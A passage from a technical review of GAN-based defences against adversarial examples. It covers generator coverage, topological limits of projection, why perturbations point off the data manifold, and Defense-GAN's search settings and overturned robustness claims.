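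A photograph of a church with a person in front of it can therefore have a larger d(x) than the same scene without the person. The distance depends on what an image shows as well as on whether someone has tampered with it. In one comparison, *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) found that an ordinary GAN had trouble reconstructing most of the 50,000 training images at every stage of training.

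*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) lists two explanations from earlier theory for such omissions. One is the limited capacity of the discriminator. The other is that GAN training may in effect minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p_g, p_data) = E[log(p_g(x) / p_data(x))]

The divergence is an average over generated inputs only, so a region that the generator never reaches adds nothing to it. A generator that reproduces half of the data perfectly and never produces the other half has p_g = 2 · p_data wherever it generates anything, which gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. A generator that sometimes produces images with zero density under the data has an infinite divergence. This objective therefore penalizes leaving out a difficult object much less than drawing it wrongly.

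### Coverage in recent GANs

GANs have since become better at covering the data. A common test is StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits, one in each colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), DCGAN produces 99 of the combinations, StyleGAN2 940 and WGAN-GP 959. The paper's new GAN produces all 1,000 in nearly the right proportions.

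For photographs, researchers usually compare generated and real images in the feature space of a trained network. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the neighbourhood of some generated image, where the spacing of the generated images sets the size of the neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image in their own neighbourhood. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) report these values for ImageNet:

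| Model | Type | Recall (*Generative Modeling via Drifting*) | Recall (*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*) | Coverage (*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (2018) | GAN | 0.28 (deeper version) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | GAN | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| GigaGAN (2023) | GAN | – | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ADM (2021) | Diffusion | – | 0.79 | 0.89 |
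| LDM (2022) | Diffusion | – | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.57 | – | – |

Both sources show a large improvement from BigGAN to StyleGAN-XL, which comes close to the diffusion models and has the highest coverage of all. *CADMA* (2026), which evaluates 11 generators on ImageNet with a different coverage score, also finds that newer GANs improve on BigGAN, but GANs still average lower than diffusion models (0.527 versus 0.708).

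The values are less dependable than the trend. StyleGAN-XL has a recall of 0.53 in one source and 0.74 in the other, so the score depends heavily on how it is computed. None of these scores measures d(x). They describe a finite sample of outputs rather than the whole range, and a generated dog that resembles a real one in feature space can differ from it in thousands of pixels. Better coverage means a GAN is less likely to omit whole kinds of image, but it does not show that the pixel distance from legitimate inputs to the range has become small compared with a perturbation.

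### Why a continuous generator bridges separate classes

The generator's range can also include points outside the real data, because the generator is continuous: a small change in the latent code causes only a small change in the output. If one code produces a 1 and another produces an 8, every code on the straight line between them is also a valid input, and the outputs form an unbroken path from the 1 to the 8. If real 1s and 8s lie on separate manifolds with a gap between them, this path must cross the gap, so the range includes points in the gap.

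We can also calculate how far from the data such a path must go. Suppose the real data form two groups, A and B, that are at least D apart, and the range touches both. Along a path from A to B within the range, the distance to A minus the distance to B changes continuously from negative to positive, so the two distances must be equal at some point. Since they add up to at least D, that point is at least D/2 from every real input, although its distance to the range is zero. For example, if every real 1 were at least 4 away from every other digit, the range would contain an image at least 2 away from every real digit. The path also passes through points at every smaller distance from the data.

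Experiments with GANs are consistent with this argument. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a Wasserstein GAN trained on points from separate line segments. The GAN learned one connected shape covering all the segments, and it generated points between them. A model with ten generators, which also learned how often to use each one, recovered the segments as separate pieces.

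*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) tested GANs on 25 small clusters arranged in a five-by-five grid. In three runs, an ordinary GAN reached only 8, 5 and 5 of the clusters. A Wasserstein GAN reached all 25 every time, but its samples spread diffusely over the grid instead of staying close to the clusters.

Generators that take a class label along with the latent code, as ImageNet GANs usually do, have a separate connected range for each label. So they don't need bridges between classes, although the data for a single class can still consist of several separate pieces.

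### Two theorems about topology

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, examined what such bridges mean for invert-and-classify. They worked with densities, so their results concern where the generator produces outputs with appreciable probability. For any density, the superlevel set at λ consists of all points where the density is at least λ. They assume that:

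- Each class lies on its own manifold, these manifolds do not touch, and together they form a closed and bounded set M.
- An observed input is a point of M plus random noise.
- The noise density is at least λ for all noise vectors shorter than some radius ε, and below λ for all those longer than some larger radius.

For each point of M, take the probability that a randomly drawn point of M lies within ε of it, and let ω be the smallest of these probabilities. Theorem 1 uses a threshold λ* of at most ω · λ. Let δ* be the length beyond which the noise density is below λ*. If every two classes are more than 2δ* apart, the superlevel set of the data at λ* contains all of M, and each of its connected pieces contains at most one class.

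In the proof, at least a share ω of the data source lies within ε of any point of M and contributes a noise density of at least λ there, so the total density at that point is at least ω · λ. At points farther than δ* from M, the density is below λ*. The superlevel set therefore contains M and stays within δ* of it. If two classes are more than 2δ* apart, the bands of width δ* around them cannot meet.

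Theorem 2 concerns a continuous generator whose latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, and real data that lie on n_X separate manifolds. It states that if n_Z is smaller than n_X, the superlevel sets of the real and generated data at λ* have different numbers of connected pieces. By Corollary 1, there is then a point where the generated data have a density of at least λ* and the real data have a lower density. Invert-and-classify could return such a point as its projection.

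The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It treats the superlevel set of the generated data as the image, under G, of the superlevel set of the latent codes. But a generator changes densities. Where it stretches the latent space, the density of its outputs falls, as the change-of-variables formula that Jang and colleagues use for training makes explicit:

p_g(G(z)) = p_z(z) / |det ∂G/∂z|

A generator can stretch the region between two classes so much that the density on the bridge falls below λ*.

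A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem fails as stated. Let the two classes be the points −5 and 5 on a line, equally likely, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With λ = 0.1 and λ* = 0.05, δ* is about 2, so the classes are far enough apart for Theorem 1. A continuous increasing function can turn a single Gaussian into exactly this distribution by sending each percentile of the Gaussian to the same percentile of the data. The real and generated densities are then identical, and both superlevel sets have two pieces even though n_Z = 1 and n_X = 2.

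This requires a slope of about 270,000 at z = 0. If the generator's slope is limited to 100, crossing a gap of width 6 takes up an interval of at least 0.06 in z. The Gaussian has a density of 0.4 near z = 0, so about 2% of all outputs would fall in the gap. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for GANs with Gaussian codes, an upper bound on precision (the share of outputs that land on the data) when the data lie on disconnected manifolds. Because the generator changes rapidly between the pieces, the paper also proposes discarding samples where the Jacobian is large. This improves the samples, but an inversion that searches all codes can still end on a bridge.

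The density of a bridge does not affect d(x), so the simple continuity argument is enough for a detector that uses only the distance. That argument is also needed when k < n, because the generator then has no density on input space and superlevel sets are undefined.

### What bridges do to projection

Jang and colleagues tested the effect on three sets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-circles ("two-moons"), three spirals and two concentric circles. They used Real NVP flows instead of GANs. These are invertible networks whose latent codes have the same number of dimensions as their outputs, in this case two. The range of such a flow is the whole plane, so d(x) would be zero for every input. To get a useful projection, they modified the search to penalize improbable latent codes.

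For l classes, the class-ignorant flow drew its codes from l − 1 Gaussians. The class-aware flow used l Gaussians and learned to map each one to a particular class. Jang and colleagues then took 100 points on each class manifold, moved each by 0.2 at right angles to the manifold in both directions, and projected the results. The projection error is the distance between the projection and the original point, so an ideal projection has zero error. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

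| Data | Class-ignorant flow | Class-aware flow |
|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.647 (0.666) | 0.148 (0.208) |
| Spirals | 1.523 (1.338) | 0.443 (0.440) |
| Circles | 0.699 (0.491) | 0.180 (0.259) |

The class-aware flows reduced the error to between 23% and 29% of its previous value. But if all the lengths use the same coordinates, leaving the points in place would give an error of 0.2. The class-ignorant projections and the class-aware projection on the spirals therefore left a larger error than the perturbation alone. On the other two datasets, the class-aware projection was only slightly better than doing nothing.

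Besides bridges, the way each search starts contributes to the difference. The class-aware method starts one search from each Gaussian and keeps the best result, while the class-ignorant method starts from a random code and can get stuck on the wrong class. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starting points and judged the resulting decision boundaries by eye. Class-aware flows still gave better boundaries.

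Using the right number of Gaussians does not guarantee separation either. The class-aware flow still joined the two moons when the two Gaussians were side by side instead of one above the other. On the concentric circles, a class-aware flow produced two pieces but did not close either into a ring, because an invertible continuous map cannot turn a solid blob into a ring. A GAN need not be invertible, so this last limitation does not necessarily apply to it.

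### Enlarged latent spaces

If a generator's range misses real images, giving the search more freedom can enlarge it. StyleGAN converts the latent code into an intermediate vector w and feeds the same w to every layer. In the extended space W+, each layer receives a separate vector. For the StyleGAN that generates 1024 by 1024 pixel images, this means 18 vectors of 512 numbers, or 9,216 numbers instead of 512.

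Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched StyleGAN's extended latent space for codes that reproduce given photographs. With a StyleGAN trained on faces, they could reproduce faces outside its training set and also images from other categories, such as cars. This flexibility is useful for photo editing, but for a detector it means that a car can lie close to the range of a face generator. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* used the original latent space because the extended one can also reproduce arbitrary images that should have no latent code.

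Repeating the same w in every layer is one of the choices available in W+, so the enlarged range contains the original one. A minimum over a larger set can never be greater, and therefore

d₊(x) ≤ d(x) for every input x

where d₊ is the distance to the enlarged range. This holds for legitimate and adversarial inputs alike. The same inequality applies when one removes the early layers of a generator and searches over the inputs to the remaining ones. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) does this to reconstruct images and finds that it reduces the representation error significantly. A detector benefits only if the distance shrinks more for legitimate inputs than for adversarial ones, and nothing in the inequality ensures that.

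Experiments by Webster and colleagues show how the advantage can disappear. Besides GANs, they tested generators trained only to reconstruct a fixed set of images, each from its own latent code. One trained on 26,000 faces reconstructed held-out faces with a median error of 0.0044, and its error on slightly distorted faces was the same. Progressive GAN's median error on held-out faces was much larger, at 0.0339, but its error rose by 40% from undistorted to distorted training faces.

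Restricting the search to plausible codes is a possible compromise. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, note that when StyleGAN reproduces images from outside its training domain, the codes are unstable: small changes to them badly distort the output. They found that a simple transformation makes the codes of ordinary images approximately Gaussian, and they penalised codes that are improbable under this Gaussian. This penalty steers the search away from remote parts of the range, but it also increases the distance of legitimate images that only an unusual code can reproduce. The search then minimises a weighted sum of distance and improbability, with weights the designer has to choose.

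## Why adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the range

A perturbation along the generator's range turns one generated image into another and leaves the distance d(x) at zero, so only a perturbation that leads off the range can increase it. Whether adversarial examples lie farther from the range than legitimate inputs therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. A range with few dimensions has far more directions leading off it than along it, so a random perturbation nearly always leads off. But attackers do not choose directions at random, so showing that a classifier's loss gradient also leads off the range requires a separate argument.

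### The part along the range and the part off it

Take a generated image G(z). The generator's Jacobian at z is a table with n rows and k columns that lists how fast each output number changes with each latent number. Its columns span the tangent space, the k directions in which the range extends from G(z). Any perturbation δ splits into a part δ_T in the tangent space and a part δ_N at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras

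‖δ‖² = ‖δ_T‖² + ‖δ_N‖²

The range is nearly flat over short distances, so some other generated image approximately equals G(z) + δ_T. The remaining difference is δ_N, so d(G(z) + δ) ≈ ‖δ_N‖.

For a random direction, we can calculate the average size of both parts. Rotate the coordinates so that the first k axes span the tangent space. A random direction favours no axis, so each of the n coordinates holds on average 1/n of the squared length, and the tangent part holds k/n of it:

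E‖δ_T‖² = (k/n) · ‖δ‖²

Suppose that n = 784, as on MNIST, that k = 100, and that the perturbation has length 1.45, a typical change of about 0.05 per pixel. The part along the range has length about 1.45 · √(100/784) = 0.52, and the part off the range about 1.45 · √(684/784) = 1.35. With k = 13, the highest estimate for MNIST by Pope and colleagues, the two parts are 0.19 and 1.44. The off-range part differs by only 6% between the two cases, so the disagreement about the intrinsic dimension of MNIST matters little. Random directions vary little around these averages. For k = 100, the share of the squared length that lies along the range is 12.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so practically no random direction runs mainly along the range.

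The same figures apply to harmless noise of the same length. If adversarial perturbations behaved like random directions, an image's distance from the range would show that it had been changed, but not that the change was deliberate.

### Images that start off the range

Real images have a representation error, which changes the calculation. Let e be the vector from the nearest generated image to the real image x, with length η. Because the nearest image minimises the distance, e is at right angles to the tangent space there. If the range is nearly flat around that point, the perturbation leaves a gap of e + δ_N, and so

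d(x + δ)² ≈ η² + ‖δ_N‖² + 2 e·δ_N

The last term can be positive or negative. The MNIST generator that Bora and colleagues inverted had an η of about 2.0. If the off-range part of a perturbation has length 1.35, the distance rises to 3.35 when that part points the same way as e, rises to 2.4 when it is at right angles to e, and falls to 0.65 when it points the opposite way. A perturbation can thus be at right angles to the range and still bring the image closer to it. Random directions are nearly always close to right angles to e, because e is only one of 684 independent directions off the range.

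An attacker who knows the generator can compute e and use it to reduce the distance. Adding a step of 0.53 against e brings the distance back from 2.4 to 2.0 and lengthens the whole perturbation from 1.45 to 1.54, or by 6%. The extra step moves the image towards its own reconstruction and might undo some of the misclassification, so the attacker could need a larger perturbation than this. Even so, a tendency to leave the tangent space does not guarantee a larger distance.

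### Why chance does not settle the direction

The k/n rule applies to directions unrelated to the range, but a classifier's loss gradient might be closely related to it. A tangent space of 100 dimensions can include the changes that gradually turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that distinguishes the two digits has to respond to these changes. If it responded only to them, its gradient would lie entirely in the tangent space, however small k/n was. An attacker who took a short step along that gradient would stay on the range.

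Even if the gradient lay along the range, FGSM would partly leave the range because it keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries follow a Gaussian distribution, 2/π (about 64%) of the perturbation's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 36% lies in other directions, most of which probably lead off the range. An ℓ∞ budget therefore tends to push attacks off the range, independently of the classifier.

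### Directions that the training data leave open

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, used codimension to explain why a classifier should respond to changes off the data manifold. Codimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus those of the manifold, so a 13-dimensional manifold in a space of 784 pixels has codimension 771. To withstand every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct on the whole tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all 784 dimensions, but the training data cover only the 13-dimensional manifold inside it. A classifier can therefore label every legitimate input correctly and still misclassify many points close to those inputs.

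This shows that errors off the manifold are possible, but not that they have to occur. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, is robust if the training examples cover the manifold densely enough. A neural network trained on the same examples has the same gaps in its data, so robustness depends on how a learning method labels inputs that fall in those gaps.

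Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argued that a well-trained network's loss gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. They assume that the expected loss is constant along the manifold around x, because training has brought it close to zero there. Moving in any tangent direction v then leaves the loss unchanged, so ∇L · v = 0.

In practice the loss is only approximately constant, so the tangent part of the gradient is small but not zero. If the off-manifold part is equally small, the gradient can point in any direction. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect the off-manifold part to be large.

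*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a reason for this tendency in a simple kind of network. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights that connect this pixel to the first layer always multiply 0, so training leaves them at their random starting values. If an attacker brightens the pixel, these weights affect the output for the first time. The same holds for every direction in which the training data do not vary.

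The theorem concerns networks of the form

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

with m hidden neurons, where the sign of N(x) decides between two classes. The entries of each wᵢ start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/n. Each uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, while gradient descent trains the wᵢ. Suppose that all training data lie in a linear subspace P of dimension n − ℓ, with ℓ at least 1, and let x₀ be any point in P. If a of the m neurons are active at x₀, meaning that wᵢ·x₀ is not negative, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights

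‖part of ∇N(x₀) at right angles to P‖ ≥ √( aℓ / (2mn) )

Every training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in P, so the part of wᵢ at right angles to P never changes. Each such part has ℓ independent random entries with variance 1/n. The sum of these parts over the a active neurons, each multiplied by ±1/√m, has an expected squared length of aℓ/(mn). The theorem guarantees a squared length of at least half that. With n = 784, ℓ = 684 and half of the neurons active, the length is therefore at least 0.47, except with negligible probability.

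A large gradient does not prove that a short perturbation changes the answer, so Melamed and colleagues proved this separately. With high probability, a perturbation at right angles to P flips the sign of N(x₀) and has a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/a′) · √(n/ℓ)

where a′ is the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x₀). Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every x₀, so one pattern works on many inputs. However, this result requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²n). With 784 pixels, that limits the network to three hidden neurons, and with the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture to about 200. The constants are also too large for practical use. If |N(x₀)| is 1 and a′ is a quarter of m, the bound on MNIST is about 48, although no two images there are more than 28 apart.

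Images fit the assumption of a linear subspace only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance of MNIST and 153 directions for 95%. The rest of the variance is spread over the remaining directions, so training does adjust some of the weights there, but slowly. Their explanation is well supported as a mechanism, but it does not predict how long adversarial perturbations will be for real networks. They also proved that using smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights during training, makes the network less sensitive to changes at right angles to the data.

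### How far real attacks leave the manifold

To measure the direction of actual attacks, Stutz and colleagues created a dataset with a known manifold. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold has at most six dimensions. They trained a small convolutional network and attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit, here an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3. They then searched for the six numbers whose image was closest to each adversarial example.

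The search nearly always led back to the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues concluded that the examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

On EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, the true manifold is unknown, so the flat space through each test image and 50 of its nearest neighbours served as a local approximation. The perturbed image's distance from this space again nearly equalled the length of the perturbation.

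By the k/n rule, a random perturbation would have 99.6% of its length off the manifold if the manifold had six dimensions out of 784, and about 97% if it had 50. The experiments show that the attacks did not mainly follow the manifold, but they cannot show that the gradient points away from it more than a random direction would, because random noise would have given almost the same histograms.

They also don't show that a detector could measure the difference. Stutz and colleagues point out that their method needs both the original image and its altered version, while a detector receives only one. In a variant that did not place the original image on the approximate manifold, they had to project the perturbation by itself, because it is so small that the projections of the original and altered images nearly coincide.

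Stutz and colleagues name only one earlier work with experimental evidence that adversarial examples leave the manifold. That work, *PixelDefend* (2017) by Yang Song and others, found that adversarial examples have low probability under a model of the data. Low probability is weaker evidence than distance from the manifold, because an unusual but genuine image can also have low probability.

### How much of the gradient lies in a generator's tangent space

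Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, compared classifier gradients directly with the tangent space of a GAN. They studied a different kind of attack, model inversion, in which someone searches a GAN's latent codes for an image that a face classifier assigns to a chosen person, in order to reveal what that person looks like. At regular intervals during this search they computed the generator's Jacobian, projected the loss gradient onto its columns and recorded

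cos φ = ‖tangent part of ∇L‖ / ‖∇L‖

This value is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For random vectors it is about √(k/n). A further test used the decoder of a VAE in place of the GAN and measured the gradients of the classifier's outputs at its training images.

| Tangent space | Dimensions | Expected by chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
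| DCGAN, small faces | 100 of 12,288 | 0.090 | slightly above chance |
| StyleGAN, large faces | 512 of 150,528 | 0.058 | slightly above chance |
| VAE, small faces | 256 of 12,288 | 0.144 | about 0.15 and 0.18 for two classifiers |

At a cosine of 0.18, the tangent component accounts for about 3% of the gradient's squared length, so the gradient points almost entirely off the range, though slightly less so than a random vector would. This fits Melamed and colleagues' explanation that leftover random weights dominate the gradient better than it fits the idea that the gradient systematically avoids the manifold. It does not refute the flat-loss argument of Stutz and colleagues, because Peng and colleagues measured different gradients. During model inversion, the loss for the chosen person is still falling, and a classifier's outputs can vary along the manifold even where its loss is flat.

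The cosine also gives a rough estimate of how much longer a perturbation must be if it stays on the range. To first order, a step of length s along the full gradient raises the loss by s · ‖∇L‖, while the best step of that length within the tangent space raises it by s · cos φ · ‖∇L‖. An attacker restricted to the range therefore needs a perturbation 1/cos φ times as long for the same effect, which is about 5.6 times at a cosine of 0.18 and 11 times at 0.09. An unrestricted attack leaves the range because it can then raise the loss by the same amount with a smaller perturbation. The longer perturbation fits within the perturbation budget only if the ordinary attack leaves enough of the budget unused. The estimate also treats the loss as linear, which becomes less reliable for longer steps.

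The direction of the gradient can also change. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a face classifier with an additional reward for gradients in the VAE's tangent space. This raised the cosine between the gradient and the tangent space from 0.175 to 0.406, while test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. At 0.406, a perturbation that stays on the range would need to be only 2.5 times as large to have the same effect. They also found that averaging the gradient over 50 slightly changed copies of an image increases its tangent component without any retraining. An attacker could use this averaging to obtain perturbations that stay closer to the range.

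### Rival explanations and what they imply for distance

Other explanations of adversarial examples rely less on the manifold or use it differently, and not all of them imply a large distance. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) attributed adversarial examples to ordinary errors. For a simple artificial dataset, they proved a bound, which holds for any classifier, relating the error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. Under this bound, most inputs are close to an error even when the error rate is very low. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the adversarial examples also lay on the spheres.

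The k/n rule explains both this result and the seemingly opposite one on FONTS. The surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 dimensions, so even a random perturbation has 99.9% of its length along the surface. On FONTS, the corresponding share is less than 9%. The sphere result shows that adversarial examples can exist without many directions leading off the manifold, but it is weak evidence about images if image data have only a few dozen dimensions.

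*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the most definite prediction about distance. In this model, a trained network's class boundary runs very close to the image manifold everywhere, with shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore almost straight off the manifold, so d(x) should grow by nearly the full length of the perturbation. According to Melamed and colleagues, experiments on synthetic and realistic data have shown that the boundary does stay this close to the manifold. The measurements on FONTS and EMNIST are also consistent with the model, but they would be consistent with any explanation in which the perturbation's direction is unrelated to the manifold.

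In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and others proposed that networks rely on features that predict the class well but that people cannot perceive. An attack would then replace a few of these fragile features with those of another class. This does not directly imply that the altered images lie far from the generator's range. If the features occur in real images, a generator good enough to reproduce them could also produce many of the altered images. If the generator cannot reproduce them, the altered images would lie off its range, but it would also miss the same features in legitimate inputs, which increases η. The low cosines that Peng and colleagues measured do not count strongly against the idea, because a GAN may leave out such fine detail.

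Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than the data manifold. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They estimated its dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the samples' variance. For a standard network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimated dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it.

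On this account, most adversarial examples lie off the data manifold because most directions lead off it. Salvatore and colleagues' theory also allows adversarial examples on the manifold, and they cite those that Stutz and colleagues found as evidence that leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. Among the 18 networks that Salvatore's group tested, the more robust ones had confident regions with fewer dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and these regions were farther from random starting points.

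The correlation does not show that the lower dimension causes the robustness, since the same training could produce both. The participation ratio of 3,060 measures how evenly the samples spread, not the strict dimension of the region where a continuous classifier's probability exceeds 0.9, which is always the full 3,072. Some of that spread may come from the starting points, because the samples start as noise spread equally in all directions and the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. Salvatore and colleagues did check that distances measured from real images closely track those measured from noise.

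In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution increased. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but hardly any new content, so it mainly adds directions that lead off the manifold, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account would require. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is this geometry or the networks' architecture.

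These accounts disagree about why adversarial perturbations tend to point off the manifold, but in several of them the tendency depends on how the classifier was trained. This can make a distance test less useful alongside a robust classifier, because training that removes the classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold changes also removes the errors the test is best at finding. The remaining errors would lie mostly along the manifold, where an accurate generator can match them about as closely as it matches legitimate inputs.

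## Finding the nearest generated point and what projection removes

No formula gives the latent code of the generated image nearest to x, so a defence has to search for it. The search determines both the distance that a detector measures and how much of a perturbation remains in the image that the classifier receives.

### The Defense-GAN procedure

Samangouei and colleagues process each input x in four steps:

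1. Draw R random starting codes.
2. From each starting code, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the code z* with the smallest error among the R results.
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier in place of x.

The classifier can be trained on ordinary images or on their reconstructions. If J is the generator's Jacobian at z, the gradient in step 2 is

∇_z ‖G(z) − x‖² = 2 Jᵀ(G(z) − x)

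Each of the gradient's k entries measures how fast the error changes along one direction of the tangent space. The part of G(z) − x perpendicular to the range does not affect the step. Peng and colleagues use the same identity to explain why gradients that pass through a generator lose their off-range components.

The search can stop only where Jᵀ(G(z) − x) is zero, meaning the remaining error is perpendicular to the range. The nearest generated image meets this condition, but other images can too. If the range folds back on itself and x lies between two folds, each fold has its own closest point, and the starting code determines which one gradient descent reaches. Because the problem is non-convex, random restarts can be used to try several of these points.

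The error of any code is an upper bound on d(x), so a failed search can make a legitimate digit look far from the range, but it can never make an input look closer to the range than it is.

### How steps and restarts affect accuracy

Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R on MNIST under a black-box attack. The attacker started with 150 legitimate digits, added synthetic images labelled by the target classifier, trained a substitute network on the combined set, and ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on reconstructions.

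| Starting codes R | Steps L | Total steps | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
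| 5 | 100 | 500 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With a single starting code, the defence misclassifies about 30% of unaltered digits. If every error came from a bad starting code and each code failed independently, two codes would raise accuracy to 91% and five to 99.8%. The measured accuracies are 86% and 95%, so some digits must be hard to find from most starting codes. Adding restarts is also a better use of computation than lengthening each search. On attacked images, twenty searches of 100 steps do better than ten searches of any length in the table.

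More steps always help on unaltered images, but accuracy on attacked images peaks at about 400 steps and then falls by 2.5 percentage points. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search retains some of the adversarial noise. A linear approximation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the generator is linear near the solution and that σᵢ measures how strongly its output responds to a change of the code in direction i. With step size s, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by

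1 − 2sσᵢ²

In a direction where 2sσᵢ² is 0.05, less than 1% of the error is left after 100 steps. Where it is 0.001, 90% is left after 100 steps, 67% after 400 and 20% after 1,600. The search therefore fits the directions of strong response first. Generated digits vary mostly in those directions, because random codes produce the largest changes there. A perturbation computed without the generator is not biased towards those directions, so more of its tangent part lies in directions that only a long search fits. Stopping the search early therefore acts as a regulariser, recovering most of the digit and leaving out much of the perturbation.

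A long search can also move the code from its random starting point to an unusual code that GAN training hardly ever sampled. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the linear one, and both may contribute. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy on attacked images falls from 55.2% at 800 steps to 53.4% at 1,600, but the standard deviation at 1,600 steps is about 2 points, so the decline is uncertain.

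The best L differs between attacked and unaltered images, and the defender doesn't know which kind it has received. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

Larger perturbations reduce accuracy much more on clothing than on digits. With L = 400 and R = 10, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers accuracy from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the Fashion-MNIST drop is not due to the defence, since at ε = 0.3 even people find many of the clothing pictures hard to recognise.

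### The original robustness claims

Samangouei and colleagues also reported strong results against white-box attackers, which later evaluations overturned. The results still help show how the defence appeared to work. The tests included FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses optimisation to look for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification. On CelebA, the classifiers predicted the gender of the person in a portrait. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on attacked images across four classifiers and, for the black-box attacks, two substitute networks. All FGSM attacks used ε = 0.3. Defense-GAN used 200 steps, with ten starting codes on the first two datasets and two on CelebA.

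| Data | Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, black-box | 21–81% | 88–94% |
| MNIST | FGSM, white-box | 2–33% | 96–99% |
| MNIST | CW, white-box | 3–14% | 92–99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, black-box | 21–51% | 37–59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, white-box | 8–14% | 63–90% |
| CelebA | FGSM, white-box | 5–10% | 91–93% |
| CelebA | CW, white-box | 4–7% | 75–82% |

Defense-GAN is more accurate against white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, than against black-box attackers, who know little. This cannot reflect its true robustness, because a white-box attacker can always submit the images a black-box attacker would have used. For one classifier on Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was 87.9% under white-box FGSM but only 47.9% under one of the black-box attacks. Its accuracy against the best white-box attack therefore could not exceed 47.9%, so the white-box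 attacks in these tests must have missed perturbations that existed.

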